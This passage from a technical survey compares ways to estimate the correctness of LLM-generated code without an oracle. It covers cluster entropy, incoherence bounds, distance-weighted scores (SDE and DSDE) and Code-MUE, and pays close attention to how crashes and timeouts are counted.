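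Ravuri and Amarasinghe calculate that with 100 samples and a gap of 0.2 between τ and *C*, this probability is at most about one in a million. That figure is right only for shares close to 0 or 1. For a threshold of 0.6 and a true share of 0.4, the formula gives about 3 in 10,000.

Either number is reassuring about the size of the cluster, but the bound doesn't measure whether the programs in it are correct. If a model misreads a task in the same way 90% of the time, more samples will only confirm more reliably that the wrong behaviour has a share of 0.9. Inferring that a program is correct because its cluster is large assumes that mistakes scatter across different behaviours, which is an empirical question. On HumanEval, four tasks had wrong programs above the threshold. In each case the model had misunderstood the description, and adding one clarifying sentence fixed it.

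If two programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, then *m* random probe inputs all miss the difference with probability (1−δ)^*m*. For programs that differ on 1% of inputs, that is 37% with 100 inputs and less than 1% with 500. The formula assumes random inputs, but here GPT-4o wrote them, and it may well leave out the cases that its programs also overlook.

### Incoherence and the least possible error

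Incoherence does come with a guarantee about correctness. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define it for a task as

I = Pr[A(X) ≠ B(X)],

where A and B are two programs sampled independently from the model and X is a randomly generated input. The error is

E = Pr[A(X) ≠ f(X)],

where f gives the correct outcome for every input. Measuring the error requires f, but measuring incoherence doesn't. The theorem that connects them is

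I ≤ 2E.

If A and B give different outcomes on X, the correct outcome f(X) can't equal both, so at least one program is wrong on X. The probability that A and B disagree is therefore at most the probability that at least one is wrong, which is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong. Both programs come from the same model and prompt, so each is wrong with probability E, and the sum is 2E.

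The error is at least half the incoherence. If two samples disagree on 30% of inputs, a sample is wrong on at least 15% of inputs on average. Incoherence does not set an upper limit on the error, because a model that always writes the same wrong program has an incoherence of 0 and an error that can be as high as 1.

The proof assumes that every input has exactly one correct outcome, which is the same each time. A task that accepts any ordering of a list breaks this assumption, because two correct programs can return different orderings. Incoherence is then positive even if the error is zero.

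### The bound on the five-program example

Suppose we draw two programs at random from P1 to P5, with replacement, and count two exceptions of the same type, or two timeouts, as agreement. All programs agree on input 1. On input 2, three programs return 3 and two return 4, so the probability of disagreement is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. On input 3, the outcomes are 0, ValueError and IndexError with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the probability is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64. On input 4, it is 0.48 again, because three programs return 2 and two time out. Averaging over the four inputs gives an incoherence of 0.40, so the error is at least 0.20.

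If the correct outputs are 6, 3, 0 and 2, then 7 of the 20 outcomes are wrong and the actual error is 0.35, which is consistent with the bound. Excluding draws that pair a program with itself would raise the incoherence to 0.50 and the minimum error to 0.25.

Other rules for comparing failures change the scores:

| Rule for failed runs | Clusters | Entropy | Largest share | Incoherence | Minimum error |
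|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same exception type or two timeouts agree | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All failures agree with one another | 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| A failure agrees with no other program | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

If all failures count as the same, P4 and P5 merge into one cluster, because they differ only in the type of exception they raise on input 3. The largest share stays at 0.4 under all three rules. He et al. instead count two crashes as partly different even if the error is the same.

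Valentin and colleagues' paper defines disagreement in terms of outputs and gives no rule for exceptions or timeouts. It mentions crashes only as a kind of failure that existing tools can already detect. The README of their code, mpi-softsec's *DiffTrust*, doesn't give a rule either, but it describes the 60-second time limit as applying to each "comparison", with 1,000 test inputs per comparison. If the limit covers all 1,000 inputs together, a program has an average of 0.06 seconds per input.

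The theorem holds under any rule for which two outcomes that match the correct one also match each other. Comparing exceptions by type meets this condition, but treating every failure as unique does not always do so. If a task requires a ValueError for negative numbers, the second rule would count two programs that correctly raise one as disagreeing, and the incoherence would be positive although neither program is wrong. Timeouts can also violate the assumption that a program's outcome is fixed, because a program whose running time is close to the limit may finish in one run and not in the next.

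Valentin and colleagues also define a stricter version, functional incoherence, as the probability that two sampled programs differ on at least one input. It obeys the same inequality, where the error is now the probability that a program is wrong on at least one input. On the four inputs of the example, two randomly drawn programs have different signatures with probability 1 − (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.72, so at least 36% of the programs must be wrong on some input, and the actual figure is 60%.

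### How many errors incoherence detects

To test incoherence, Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models at temperature 0.6. The tasks came from HumanEval and a hand-checked set of 426 MBPP problems. A fuzzer generated 1,000 new inputs per task from the benchmark's test inputs by altering values, shuffling lists and varying strings. For each input, they drew two of the ten programs at random and compared their outputs. They also measured error on the fuzzed inputs by comparing the programs' outputs with those of the benchmark's reference solution.

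The averages over all 16 models were:

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 30% | 11% |
| Mean incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Tasks with errors that incoherence detected | 69% | 66% |
| Mean error where incoherence was zero | 19% | 5% |
| Rank correlation between incoherence and error | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Detection here means that the programs disagreed at least once on a task for which the model made at least one error. The figures therefore count tasks, although the paper's abstract describes the result as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs. A disagreement shows that at least one of the samples is wrong, but not which one, so the program the user sees may be correct.

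The guaranteed minimum is far below the actual error. On MBPP, a mean incoherence of 12% guarantees a mean error of at least 6%, which is a fifth of the actual error. On HumanEval, the guaranteed minimum is about a quarter of the actual error. Incoherence is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as an estimate of how often the programs are wrong.

Averages also hide large differences between models. The extended version of *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) reports the results separately, and these are three of the models on HumanEval:

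| Model | Mean error | Detected | Mean error where incoherence was zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

When samples from Llama 3 8B agreed, the expected error fell from 21.4% to 2.6%. Claude 4 Opus made few errors but usually made them in all ten samples, so the tasks on which its programs agreed were nearly as error-prone as the rest. Claude 4 Sonnet was similar, with a detection rate of 28%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, had a rate of 72%. Because the rates vary so much, the average of 66% is a poor guide to any particular model.

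Sampling more programs per task helps, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o, sampling two programs per task detected 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors, sampling ten detected just over 70%, and sampling fifty detected about 81%.

Valentin and colleagues emphasise that incoherence produces no false positives. This follows from the theorem, because if the error is zero, so is the incoherence. In their experiment it also follows from how they define an error. Fuzzing can produce inputs that the task doesn't allow, and whatever the reference solution does with them counts as correct. A program that handles such an input differently is therefore wrong by definition, and a disagreement about the input counts as a detected error, though a user might reasonably call it a false alarm.

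The incoherence scores also ranked models well. Ordering the 16 models by the share of tasks on which their programs never disagreed gave almost the same result as ordering them by the share of tasks without errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. A ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, so it can be accurate even though the score misses a third of the tasks with errors.

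### Symbolic execution instead of test runs

Scores such as cluster entropy can be computed from clusters made by any method, including methods that don't run the programs on probe inputs. Sharma and David used CrossHair, a symbolic-execution tool for Python, to search for an input on which two programs behave differently. They put the programs in different clusters if CrossHair found such an input within ten seconds, and in the same cluster otherwise.

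Nobody has to think of the right probe inputs, but failing to find a difference counts as agreement. CrossHair's documentation, *The Details*, demonstrates the comparison on a function before and after an edit. Two programs that a model wrote separately may have much less in common and take longer to compare.

What happens to a program that would crash depends on the kind of failure:

- A program that is invalid from the start gets a cluster of its own. Ten such programs would form ten clusters, and the entropy would be at its maximum.
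- A program that raises an exception on some inputs can be told apart from one that doesn't, if the tool reaches such an input in time. A test specification for CrossHair by the software company Tessl includes this case. Sharma and David don't explain how they compare two programs that both raise exceptions.
- A program that never finishes may use up the ten seconds without producing a counterexample, in which case it counts as equivalent to the program it was compared with.

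The last case can affect other comparisons, because the algorithm enforces transitivity. If A matches B and B matches C, it puts A and C in the same cluster. So if B hangs and the tool runs out of time comparing it with A and with C, all three go into one cluster, even if the tool has found an input on which A and C differ. A timeout would then lower the uncertainty score, when it should probably raise it.

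Sharma and David's entropy formula, H = −Σ log *p*, is also unusual because it omits the factor *p* that Shannon entropy has before the logarithm. This changes the result in their example with the passengers over 60, where the three wrong programs from CodeGen had normalised probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, and each formed its own cluster. With base-10 logarithms, the printed formula gives a score of 7.4, which they interpret as high uncertainty. Shannon entropy would be about 0.005 nats, or near certainty, because the model put almost all its probability on one wrong program.

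Giving each program the same weight avoids this problem. The Shannon entropy of the three CodeGen programs is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the maximum for three samples. Sharma and David also tried equal weights, which worked about as well as the model's own probabilities. On easy LiveCodeBench problems with five samples from GPT-3.5, the correlation between the uncertainty score and the share of tests passed was −0.51 with equal weights and −0.56 with length-normalised probabilities. It was only −0.04 with the original method for natural language, so nearly all of the signal came from comparing what the programs do.

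### Asking a language model whether two programs match

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, examined why semantic entropy does badly on code. The language-inference model, a small model that checks whether one answer implies another, almost never detects a difference between two programs, so it puts nearly all samples into a single cluster. The entropy is then close to zero for every task, whether the code is right or wrong.

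Bouchard and colleagues replaced this model with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that decides whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. The first program starts a cluster. Each later program joins the first cluster whose representative the judge considers equivalent to it, or starts a new one if there is none. The score is still the entropy of the clusters.

They tested this on 1,711 problems with five models from OpenAI and Google, using one greedy program and ten samples per problem. The ranges of AUROC across the five models were:

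| Language | Language-inference clusters | LLM-judged clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one model at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

Both columns use the same entropy formula, so the improvement comes from better clusters. A simpler score, the share of samples that the judge labels equivalent to the greedy program, did about as well on Python, at 0.83 to 0.87.

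The judge mostly errs by separating programs that behave alike, which makes the model look less certain than it is. When Bouchard and colleagues checked its clusters by running the programs, over 93% of the programs in a cluster belonged together, but unnecessary splits affected 10% to 18% of the Python samples and up to 45% of the SQL samples.

A judge doesn't run the programs, so it has to predict crashes from the code, which is easy for a missing import and hard for an index that goes out of range only on certain lists. It also can't measure how long a program takes. But restricting the judge to valid inputs could help with crashes that don't matter. In He and colleagues' task with the largest digits, running the ten programs on a negative number splits them into clusters of eight and two, with an entropy of 0.50, because two raise a ValueError. If the task only allows positive numbers,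 a good judge would put all ten in one cluster, with an entropy of 0. That is the better answer, since both approaches are correct.

Bouchard and colleagues did not compare how well the judge and clusters from actual test runs predict correctness. They recommend running the code when good tests and a reliable sandbox are available, and using the judge otherwise, for instance when a query needs a private database.

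## Weighting crashes against differing outputs

Cluster entropy is the same whether two groups of programs differ on one of ten probe inputs or on all ten. In May 2026, He, Sharma and David proposed two scores that also measure how much the groups differ. The scores give a disagreement more weight when it occurs on more inputs, and they weight failed runs on a separate scale.

### Costs, distances and two scores

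The calculation starts with a cost δ for each pair of outcomes on one input:

| Outcomes of the two programs | Cost |
|---|---|
| Same returned value | 0 |
| Different returned values | 1 |
| One returned value, one failure | *a* = 1 |
| Two failures with different errors | *b* = 0.8 |
| Two failures with the same error | *c* = 0.6 |

He and colleagues set *a*, *b* and *c* by hand and acknowledge that these have no canonical values. By default, a failure is as far from a returned value as two different values are from each other. Two failures are a little closer, and closer still if the error is the same. All differing returned values are equally far apart, so 42 is as far from 41 as it is from an empty list.

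All programs in a behaviour cluster have the same execution signature, so one program can stand for its whole cluster. The distance between two different clusters *i* and *j* is their average cost over the *N* inputs,

*d*ᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) Σₖ δ(*o*ₖ(*C*ᵢ), *o*ₖ(*C*ⱼ)),

and the distance from a cluster to itself is 0. Semantic Distance Entropy (SDE) weights each distance by the shares *p* of the two clusters and adds up the results:

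SDE = Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ, over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy (DSDE) measures only from cluster *s*, which contains the program shown to the user:

DSDE = Σ *p*ⱼ *d*ₛⱼ, over all clusters *j*.

Despite its name, *s* isn't necessarily the largest cluster. With ten programs, the maximum is 0.45 for SDE and 0.9 for DSDE, so a score of 0.3 indicates a different level of disagreement on each measure.

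### The scores for the five programs

In the five-program example, P1 and P2 form one cluster and the other programs are on their own. If two timeouts count as the same error, the distances are:

| | P1 and P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| P4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |
| P5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |

P3 and P4, for example, agree on input 1 (penalty 0), return different values on input 2 (penalty 1) and both raise a ValueError on input 3 (penalty 0.6). On input 4, only P4 times out (penalty 1). The average penalty is 2.6/4 = 0.65.

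The cluster of P1 and P2 has a share of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, so

SDE = 0.4 × 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75) + 0.2 × 0.2 × (0.65 + 0.70 + 0.35) = 0.208.

If the user sees P1, DSDE is 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 0.35. It is 0.37 for P3, 0.50 for P4 and 0.51 for P5. If the correct outputs are 6, 3, 0 and 2, P1 makes no mistakes, P3 makes one, and P4 and P5 make three each, so the order of the DSDE values fits the number of mistakes. SDE is 0.208 whichever program the user sees.

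The average DSDE over all five programs is 0.416, twice the SDE. The ratio is always two because averaging over the shown program counts every pair of clusters twice, once for each cluster in the pair. SDE therefore describes the task, while DSDE describes one program's position among the samples.

### Rao's quadratic entropy and incoherence

SDE adapts a formula from ecology. According to *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, Rao's quadratic entropy dates from 1982 and measures the diversity of a biological population as

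Q = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ,

where the *p* are the shares of the species and the sum includes every pair in both orders. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* interprets Q as the mean distance between two individuals picked at random. SDE includes each pair only once, so it is half of Q.

The choice of distance determines what Q measures. *Dimensions of biodiversity loss*, a study of European bees, applied the formula with three sets of distances. The first was based on the species' traits, the second on their evolutionary ancestry, and the third used a distance of 1 between any two different species. With the third, Q is the probability that two randomly picked bees belong to different species, which ecologists call the Gini–Simpson index.

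The costs *a*, *b* and *c* can be changed in the same way. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, every difference counts as 1 and matching errors count as 0. The incoherence of Valentin and colleagues, measured on the probe inputs, is then twice the SDE. For the five programs, SDE is 0.20 and incoherence is 0.40, the figure from the previous section. With the default costs, SDE is only slightly higher, at 0.208.

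With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, SDE also can't exceed the error, because Valentin and colleagues proved that incoherence is at most twice the error. With the default values, it can. Suppose a task requires a ValueError for negative numbers, nine of the ten probe inputs are negative, and every program correctly raises one. On the tenth input, half the programs return the right value and half return a wrong one. The error is 0.05, because half the programs are wrong on a tenth of the inputs. SDE is 0.025 with *c* = 0, but 0.16 with *c* = 0.6, which is more than three times the error.

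He and colleagues also tested DiffTrust, Valentin and colleagues' software for measuring incoherence. With samples from GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, it had an AUROC of 0.534, barely above chance, while SDE had 0.826. The formulas' different weights can hardly explain this gap, because on the same programs and inputs the formulas differ only when both programs fail, and doubling a score doesn't change how it ranks tasks. DiffTrust compares one random pair of programs per input, while SDE averages over all pairs, but with 1,000 inputs this adds little noise. The gap may instead come from how DiffTrust runs LiveCodeBench programs or records their failures.

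### Two clusters, close together or far apart

To show what distance adds, He and colleagues compare pairs of LiveCodeBench tasks whose programs split in the same proportions. The first pair is task 3367, the largest-digit task in which two of ten programs raise a ValueError on a negative number, and "Glass and Mug", which simulates pouring water between two vessels.

| | Task 3367 | Glass and Mug |
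|---|---|---|
| Cluster sizes | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distance between the clusters | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Size of the shown program's cluster | 8 | 2 |
| SDE | 0.016 | 0.160 |
| DSDE | 0.020 | 0.800 |
| Shown program passes all tests | yes | no |

Cluster entropy is the same for both tasks, but SDE is ten times higher for Glass and Mug, where the two clusters give different outputs on every input. Both clusters are wrong: eight programs empty the glass when they should be filling it, and the other two keep filling the mug until the glass is full. DSDE is 40 times higher for Glass and Mug. A factor of ten comes from the distance, and a factor of four from the shown program being in the minority cluster.

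He and colleagues describe the two programs that raise a ValueError in task 3367 as failing. But Doocs' *3079. Find the Sum of Encrypted Integers* limits inputs to integers from 1 to 1,000, so a valid input never contains a minus sign. Both clusters are therefore correct, and the ideal score would be 0. DSDE comes close because only one of the ten probe inputs exposed the difference. If five had contained negative numbers, the same programs would have had a distance of 0.5 and a DSDE of 0.1. A later section covers how often such inputs cause false alarms.

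The score for task 3367 is low because the programs agreed on nine of the ten inputs. On the remaining input, one program crashed where another returned a value. That counts as 1, the same as a wrong number would, so crashes get no special weight.

In the second pair, each task has six correct programs and four wrong ones, and the shown program is wrong. One task asks for the next three-digit number whose first two digits multiply to give the third, such as 326. The four wrong programs add 1 to the starting number before checking it, so they fail only when the starting number already qualifies. The distance between the correct and wrong clusters is 0.30, DSDE is 0.18, and the shown program passes two-thirds of the tests. The other task asks for the squares of the number of distinct elements in parts of a list, but the four wrong programs square how often each element occurs. The two clusters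 differ on every input, DSDE is 0.60, and the shown program passes no tests.

These examples support counting the inputs on which programs differ, but they provide almost no evidence about *b* and *c*. A distance of 0.10 or 1.00 over ten inputs can only come from costs of 0 and 1, so *b* and *c* did not affect the distance in three of the four tasks. They probably did not affect it in the fourth either, where a distance of 0.30 most likely means that the programs returned different numbers on three inputs.

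### The price of a shared crash

The cost *c* applies when two programs fail with the same error, but only if they belong to different clusters. This has an odd consequence. Suppose two programs raise the same error on nine inputs and return different values on the tenth. Their distance is

(9 × 0.6 + 1)/10 = 0.64.

If they return the same value on the tenth input, their signatures are identical, so they belong to the same cluster and their distance is 0.

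The change on the tenth input accounts for only 0.10 of the difference. The other 0.54 comes from the nine shared crashes, which added nothing to the distance while the programs agreed on every input. If the programs had returned the same values on those nine inputs instead of crashing, the distance would have risen from 0 to 0.10.

It is unclear what a same-error cost above zero is meant to express. It could reflect a sensible doubt about whether the two crashes have the same cause, but that doubt applies equally to two programs in the same cluster, where a shared crash has a cost of zero. Ren and colleagues instead count two exceptions of the same type as full agreement, which amounts to *c* = 0. They argue that different types often point to different faults in the program's logic.

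Alternatively, *c* could be a penalty for crashing, on the grounds that a crash is a bad sign even when other programs crash too. In that case, unanimous crashes should raise the uncertainty score. But if ten programs all lack the same import and crash in the same way on every input, SDE and DSDE are both 0, the lowest possible uncertainty.

Penalties for particular kinds of failure have a history in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, ran each generated program on unit tests and gave it one of four rewards:

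| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes all tests | +1.0 |

Le and colleagues also trained a second network to predict which of the four results a program would get. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, names sparse feedback as the main difficulty with rewards based on running code. A model that rarely solves a problem would learn little from a reward for success alone. With graded penalties, it still gets a higher reward for a wrong answer than for a crash.

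This use of grading is easier to justify than *c* because the tests include correct answers and each program is penalized for its own crash. SDE penalizes a program for a shared crash only if it also disagrees with the other program somewhere. Le and colleagues also treat a crash as worse than a wrong answer, whereas SDE's default *a* = 1 treats a crash in one program and a value from the other the same as two conflicting values.

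Setting *c* to 0 would remove the inconsistency and make SDE measure only disagreement, though two different errors would still receive a reduced penalty. Reporting the share of failed runs separately could then let a user distinguish ten programs that return the same answer from ten that crash in the same way.

### Learned weights

He and colleagues checked whether they could improve on their hand-picked values of *a*, *b* and *c*. For each model, they fitted the values on 80% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and tested them on the other 20%. They repeated this for GPT-4o-mini at two other temperatures.

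| Model and temperature | Learned *a*, *b*, *c* | Default AUROC | Learned AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 0.6 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.821 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 0.6 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.808 | 0.797 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.6 | 0.97, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.2 | 0.51, 0.41, 0.31 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.6 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.853 | 0.845 |

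Learning the weights changed AUROC by about 0.01 at most, and in five of the six settings the learned weights did slightly worse than the defaults. The learned weights vary widely. For Claude Opus 4.5, a shared error weighs a little over a quarter as much as a crash opposed to a returned value, while for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite the two weigh the same. For GPT-4o-mini, a crash opposed to a value weighs as much as a conflict between two values at temperature 0.6, but only half as much at 0.2.

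When all three penalties are equal, as in two of the settings, the distance increases by the same amount for every input on which at least one of the two programs fails, even if both fail with the same error.

If such different weights give nearly the same AUROC, the data are weak evidence of how serious each kind of failure is. He et al. conclude that the defaults are good enough for LiveCodeBench. The table supports that, but it equally supports the conclusion that many other values would be good enough.

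Their explanation is that failures are too rare for the costs to matter much, since only about two or three runs in ten were abnormal. They expect learned costs to help more where programs fail more often. That is plausible, but these experiments all use the same benchmark and don't test it.

The two columns may cover different tasks, because the default figures match DSDE's AUROC on the whole benchmark to three decimal places, while the learned costs were meant to be tested on a fifth of it, about 211 tasks. In that case, differences of 0.01 could easily be chance. An AUROC of 0.84 on 211 tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.03 if about half of them are failures.

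### Partial agreement without crash costs

Ren and colleagues use partial agreement in a different way. They calculate the share of inputs on which each pair of programs behaves identically and arrange these shares in a matrix, with a row and a column for each program. Two exceptions of the same type count as identical behaviour, but two timeouts do not. They then divide the matrix by the number of programs and calculate its eigenvalues, which sum to 1 and play the role that cluster shares play in cluster entropy. The von Neumann entropy is

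H = −Σ λ ln λ,

where the λ are the eigenvalues. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of programs gives a score between 0 and 1.

If programs in different clusters never agree on any input, the eigenvalues are the cluster shares, and the result equals cluster entropy. Partial agreement between clusters lowers the result. For the five programs, the eigenvalues are about 0.60, 0.24, 0.12, 0.04 and 0, so the entropy is 1.03, below the cluster entropy of 1.33. The final score is 0.64.

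Ren and colleagues considered using the average agreement between pairs, which is close to what SDE measures, but objected that it hides how the agreement is distributed. For example, ten programs for one task might split into two groups of five that differ on all nine probe inputs, while ten programs for another task might agree on four inputs but return ten different values on each of the other five. SDE would be 0.25 for both tasks.

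The second task is more worrying because, if each input has a single right answer, at most one of its ten programs can be correct, compared with up to five on the first task. Von Neumann entropy is accordingly higher for the second task (1.79, against 0.69 for the first), as is plain cluster entropy (2.30, against 0.69). SDE gains information by counting the inputs on which programs differ, but loses information about how many different behaviours there are.

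Ren and colleagues compared their score with measures based on text, embeddings, program length and token probabilities, none of which run the code. Their main results therefore don't show how much of the score's advantage comes from partial agreement and how much from running the programs at all.

### Running the code or grading the disagreement

Some figures that He and colleagues collected for another purpose help to separate these two effects. To check whether the time limit matters, which the next section takes up, they ran GPT-4o-mini's LiveCodeBench programs with three different limits. They reported the AUROC of SDE, DSDE and a third score labelled "SE":

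| Time limit per input | SE | SDE | DSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.819 |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.844 |
| 0.3 seconds | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.821 |

SE presumably stands for semantic entropy, but it can't be the semantic entropy in the paper's main comparison. That baseline uses an LLM to judge whether programs are equivalent, and its AUROC for the same model and benchmark was only 0.607. It also doesn't run the programs, so a time limit would not affect it, whereas the SE in this table rises and falls with the limit, as SDE and DSDE do.

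SE is most likely the entropy of the execution clusters, or cluster entropy. The name would fit, since Sharma and David, two of the three authors, had already used "semantic entropy" for entropy over groups of programs that behave alike. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* also uses the term this way, for groups of programs with identical outputs on a set of test inputs.

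On that reading, at the standard limit of 0.2 seconds, most of the improvement comes from running the code:

- Replacing the LLM's groups with execution clusters raises AUROC from 0.607 to 0.824.
- Weighting the disagreements by distance, as SDE does, raises it to 0.826.
- Measuring from the shown program, as DSDE does, raises it to 0.844.

About 0.217 of the total gain of 0.237 comes from the execution clusters, and 0.002 comes from the step to SDE. This is an inference from one model on one benchmark, and it depends on what SE means. At 0.3 seconds, SDE's lead over SE was still small, at 0.010.

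Distance matters more for predicting how many tests a program passes than for predicting whether it passes them all. At the 0.2-second limit, the correlation with the share of tests passed was −0.543 for SE, −0.589 for SDE and −0.624 for DSDE. This makes sense because distance is largely the share of probe inputs on which programs differ, and a program that differs from the others on a few inputs may well fail only a few tests. AUROC is based on strict pass or fail, so a program that fails one test counts the same as one that fails them all.

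DSDE's 0.018 gain over SDE may not come from graded distances either. If every distance between clusters were 1, DSDE would be the share of samples that behave differently from the shown program, which is 0.6 for P1. Comparing this simpler score with DSDE on the same runs would show whether the distances help once the score is specific to one program.

The simpler score from Bouchard and colleagues compares the samples with a single program, the greedy one. Using only one program for comparison made no difference for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, where the score and entropy over LLM-judged clusters both had an AUROC of 0.859.

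Bouchard and colleagues' result also casts some doubt on the conclusion that running the code is what matters. They used the same model and benchmark as He and colleagues and ran no programs to compute their scores, yet they reached 0.859, while He and colleagues' LLM-judged baseline reached 0.607. The experiments differ in sampling temperature (1.0 against 0.6) and in the program whose correctness the score predicts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the baseline was a weak version of LLM judging. When Bouchard and colleagues replaced their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, AUROC fell by up to 0.07. Sorting the programs into the right groups seems to matter most, and a good judge can apparently do that about as well as ten test runs.

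## Timeouts and code that does not parse

In the five-program example, P4 and P5 both timed out on input 4. An exception shows where a program failed, and its type suggests why, but a timeout shows only that the program was still running when the sandbox stopped it. P4 might have returned 2 a moment later, or it might have been in an endless loop. No general procedure can tell these cases apart, because that would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

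Most exceptions are the same on any computer, but whether a program times out depends on how fast the machine is, what else it is running, and the time limit the researchers chose.

### Limits from 0.2 to 60 seconds

The time limits in use differ by a factor of 300, and researchers also disagree about whether two timeouts count as the same outcome. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026), for example, groups programs by execution signature to choose one of them, and it records a timeout like any other outcome, so two timeouts match.

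| Work | Limit | What two timeouts count as |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 0.2 seconds per input | Presumably the same error |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | 4 seconds per test | Two failed tests |
| Ren and colleagues | 5 seconds per input | Disagreement |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5 seconds per input | Agreement |
| Valentin and colleagues | 60 seconds per execution, including compilation | Not specified |

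Even equal time limits would allow different amounts of work, because He and colleagues used an Apple M4 Pro chip and Valentin and colleagues used a 64-core AMD server.

How much a longer time limit helps depends on the program. Raising the limit from 0.2 seconds to 5 seconds gives a program 25 times as long to run. A program whose running time grows with the square of a list's length can then handle a list five times as long, but one whose running time grows tenfold with each extra digit of a number can handle only one more digit.

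Short limits reduce the time lost to hanging programs. Ren and colleagues run 100 programs on up to 20 inputs with a 5-second limit, so a task could take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, if every run hung and none ran in parallel. The 100 runs by He and colleagues can take at most 20 seconds in total. Hanging seems to be rare in practice. Ren and colleagues report an average of 0.08, apparently in seconds, for all the runs of a task. A single timeout takes 5 seconds, so either very few tasks had one or the average leaves them out.

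### How Code-MUE compares programs

Code-MUE, the method that Ren and colleagues published in October 2026, has the most explicit rules for timeouts and for code that does not parse. It samples programs at temperature 1 and runs them on two kinds of probe inputs, in equal numbers:

- Boundary inputs come from fixed lists. The software reads the types of the function's arguments and picks values that often cause trouble. For numbers, these include 0, −1, a tiny fraction and sys.maxsize, a constant that is about 9.2 quintillion on a modern computer. For strings and lists, they include empty ones and ones with a single element.
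- Typical inputs come from a language model, which reads the task and writes, say, five varied lists for a sorting function.

If there are too few boundary values for the function's types, the model writes more typical inputs to make up the number.

Code-MUE counts two programs as agreeing on an input if both raise the same type of exception, but not if both time out. A program that does not parse agrees with no other program on any input. Every program agrees fully with itself, even if it times out or does not parse.

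Ren and colleagues don't count matching timeouts as agreement because one program may be in an endless loop while the other is running a long but finite calculation. That concern is reasonable, but it also applies to exceptions, since two programs can raise a ValueError for unrelated reasons.

The rule also treats two versions of the same bug differently. A Python function that keeps calling itself soon hits the limit on nested calls and raises a RecursionError, while an infinite loop raises no exception and times out. If ten programs all recurse endlessly, Code-MUE records full agreement, but if all ten loop endlessly, it records none.

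### From agreement to a score

For each pair of programs, Code-MUE records in a matrix *W* the share of the *K* inputs on which the two agree. It calculates its score from the eigenvalues of *W*/*N*, where *N* is the number of programs. A number is an eigenvalue of a matrix if there is a list of weights, one per program and not all zero, for which multiplying the matrix by the list gives the same result as multiplying every weight by that number.

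Two simple cases show how the eigenvalues reflect agreement:

- **All programs agree.** Every entry of *W* is 1, so *W*/*N* replaces each weight with the average of all the weights. If all the weights are equal, nothing changes, so one eigenvalue is 1. If the weights add up to zero, they all become zero, so the other eigenvalues are 0.
- **No two programs agree.** *W* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so *W*/*N* simply divides every weight by *N*. All *N* eigenvalues are 1/*N*.

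The eigenvalues add up to 1 because their sum equals that of the *N* diagonal entries of *W*/*N*, each of which is 1/*N*. If none is negative, they can be treated as a probability distribution, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains for matrices like this one. Code-MUE's score is their von Neumann entropy divided by its largest possible value, ln *N*, so the score is 0 when all programs agree and 1 when no two do.

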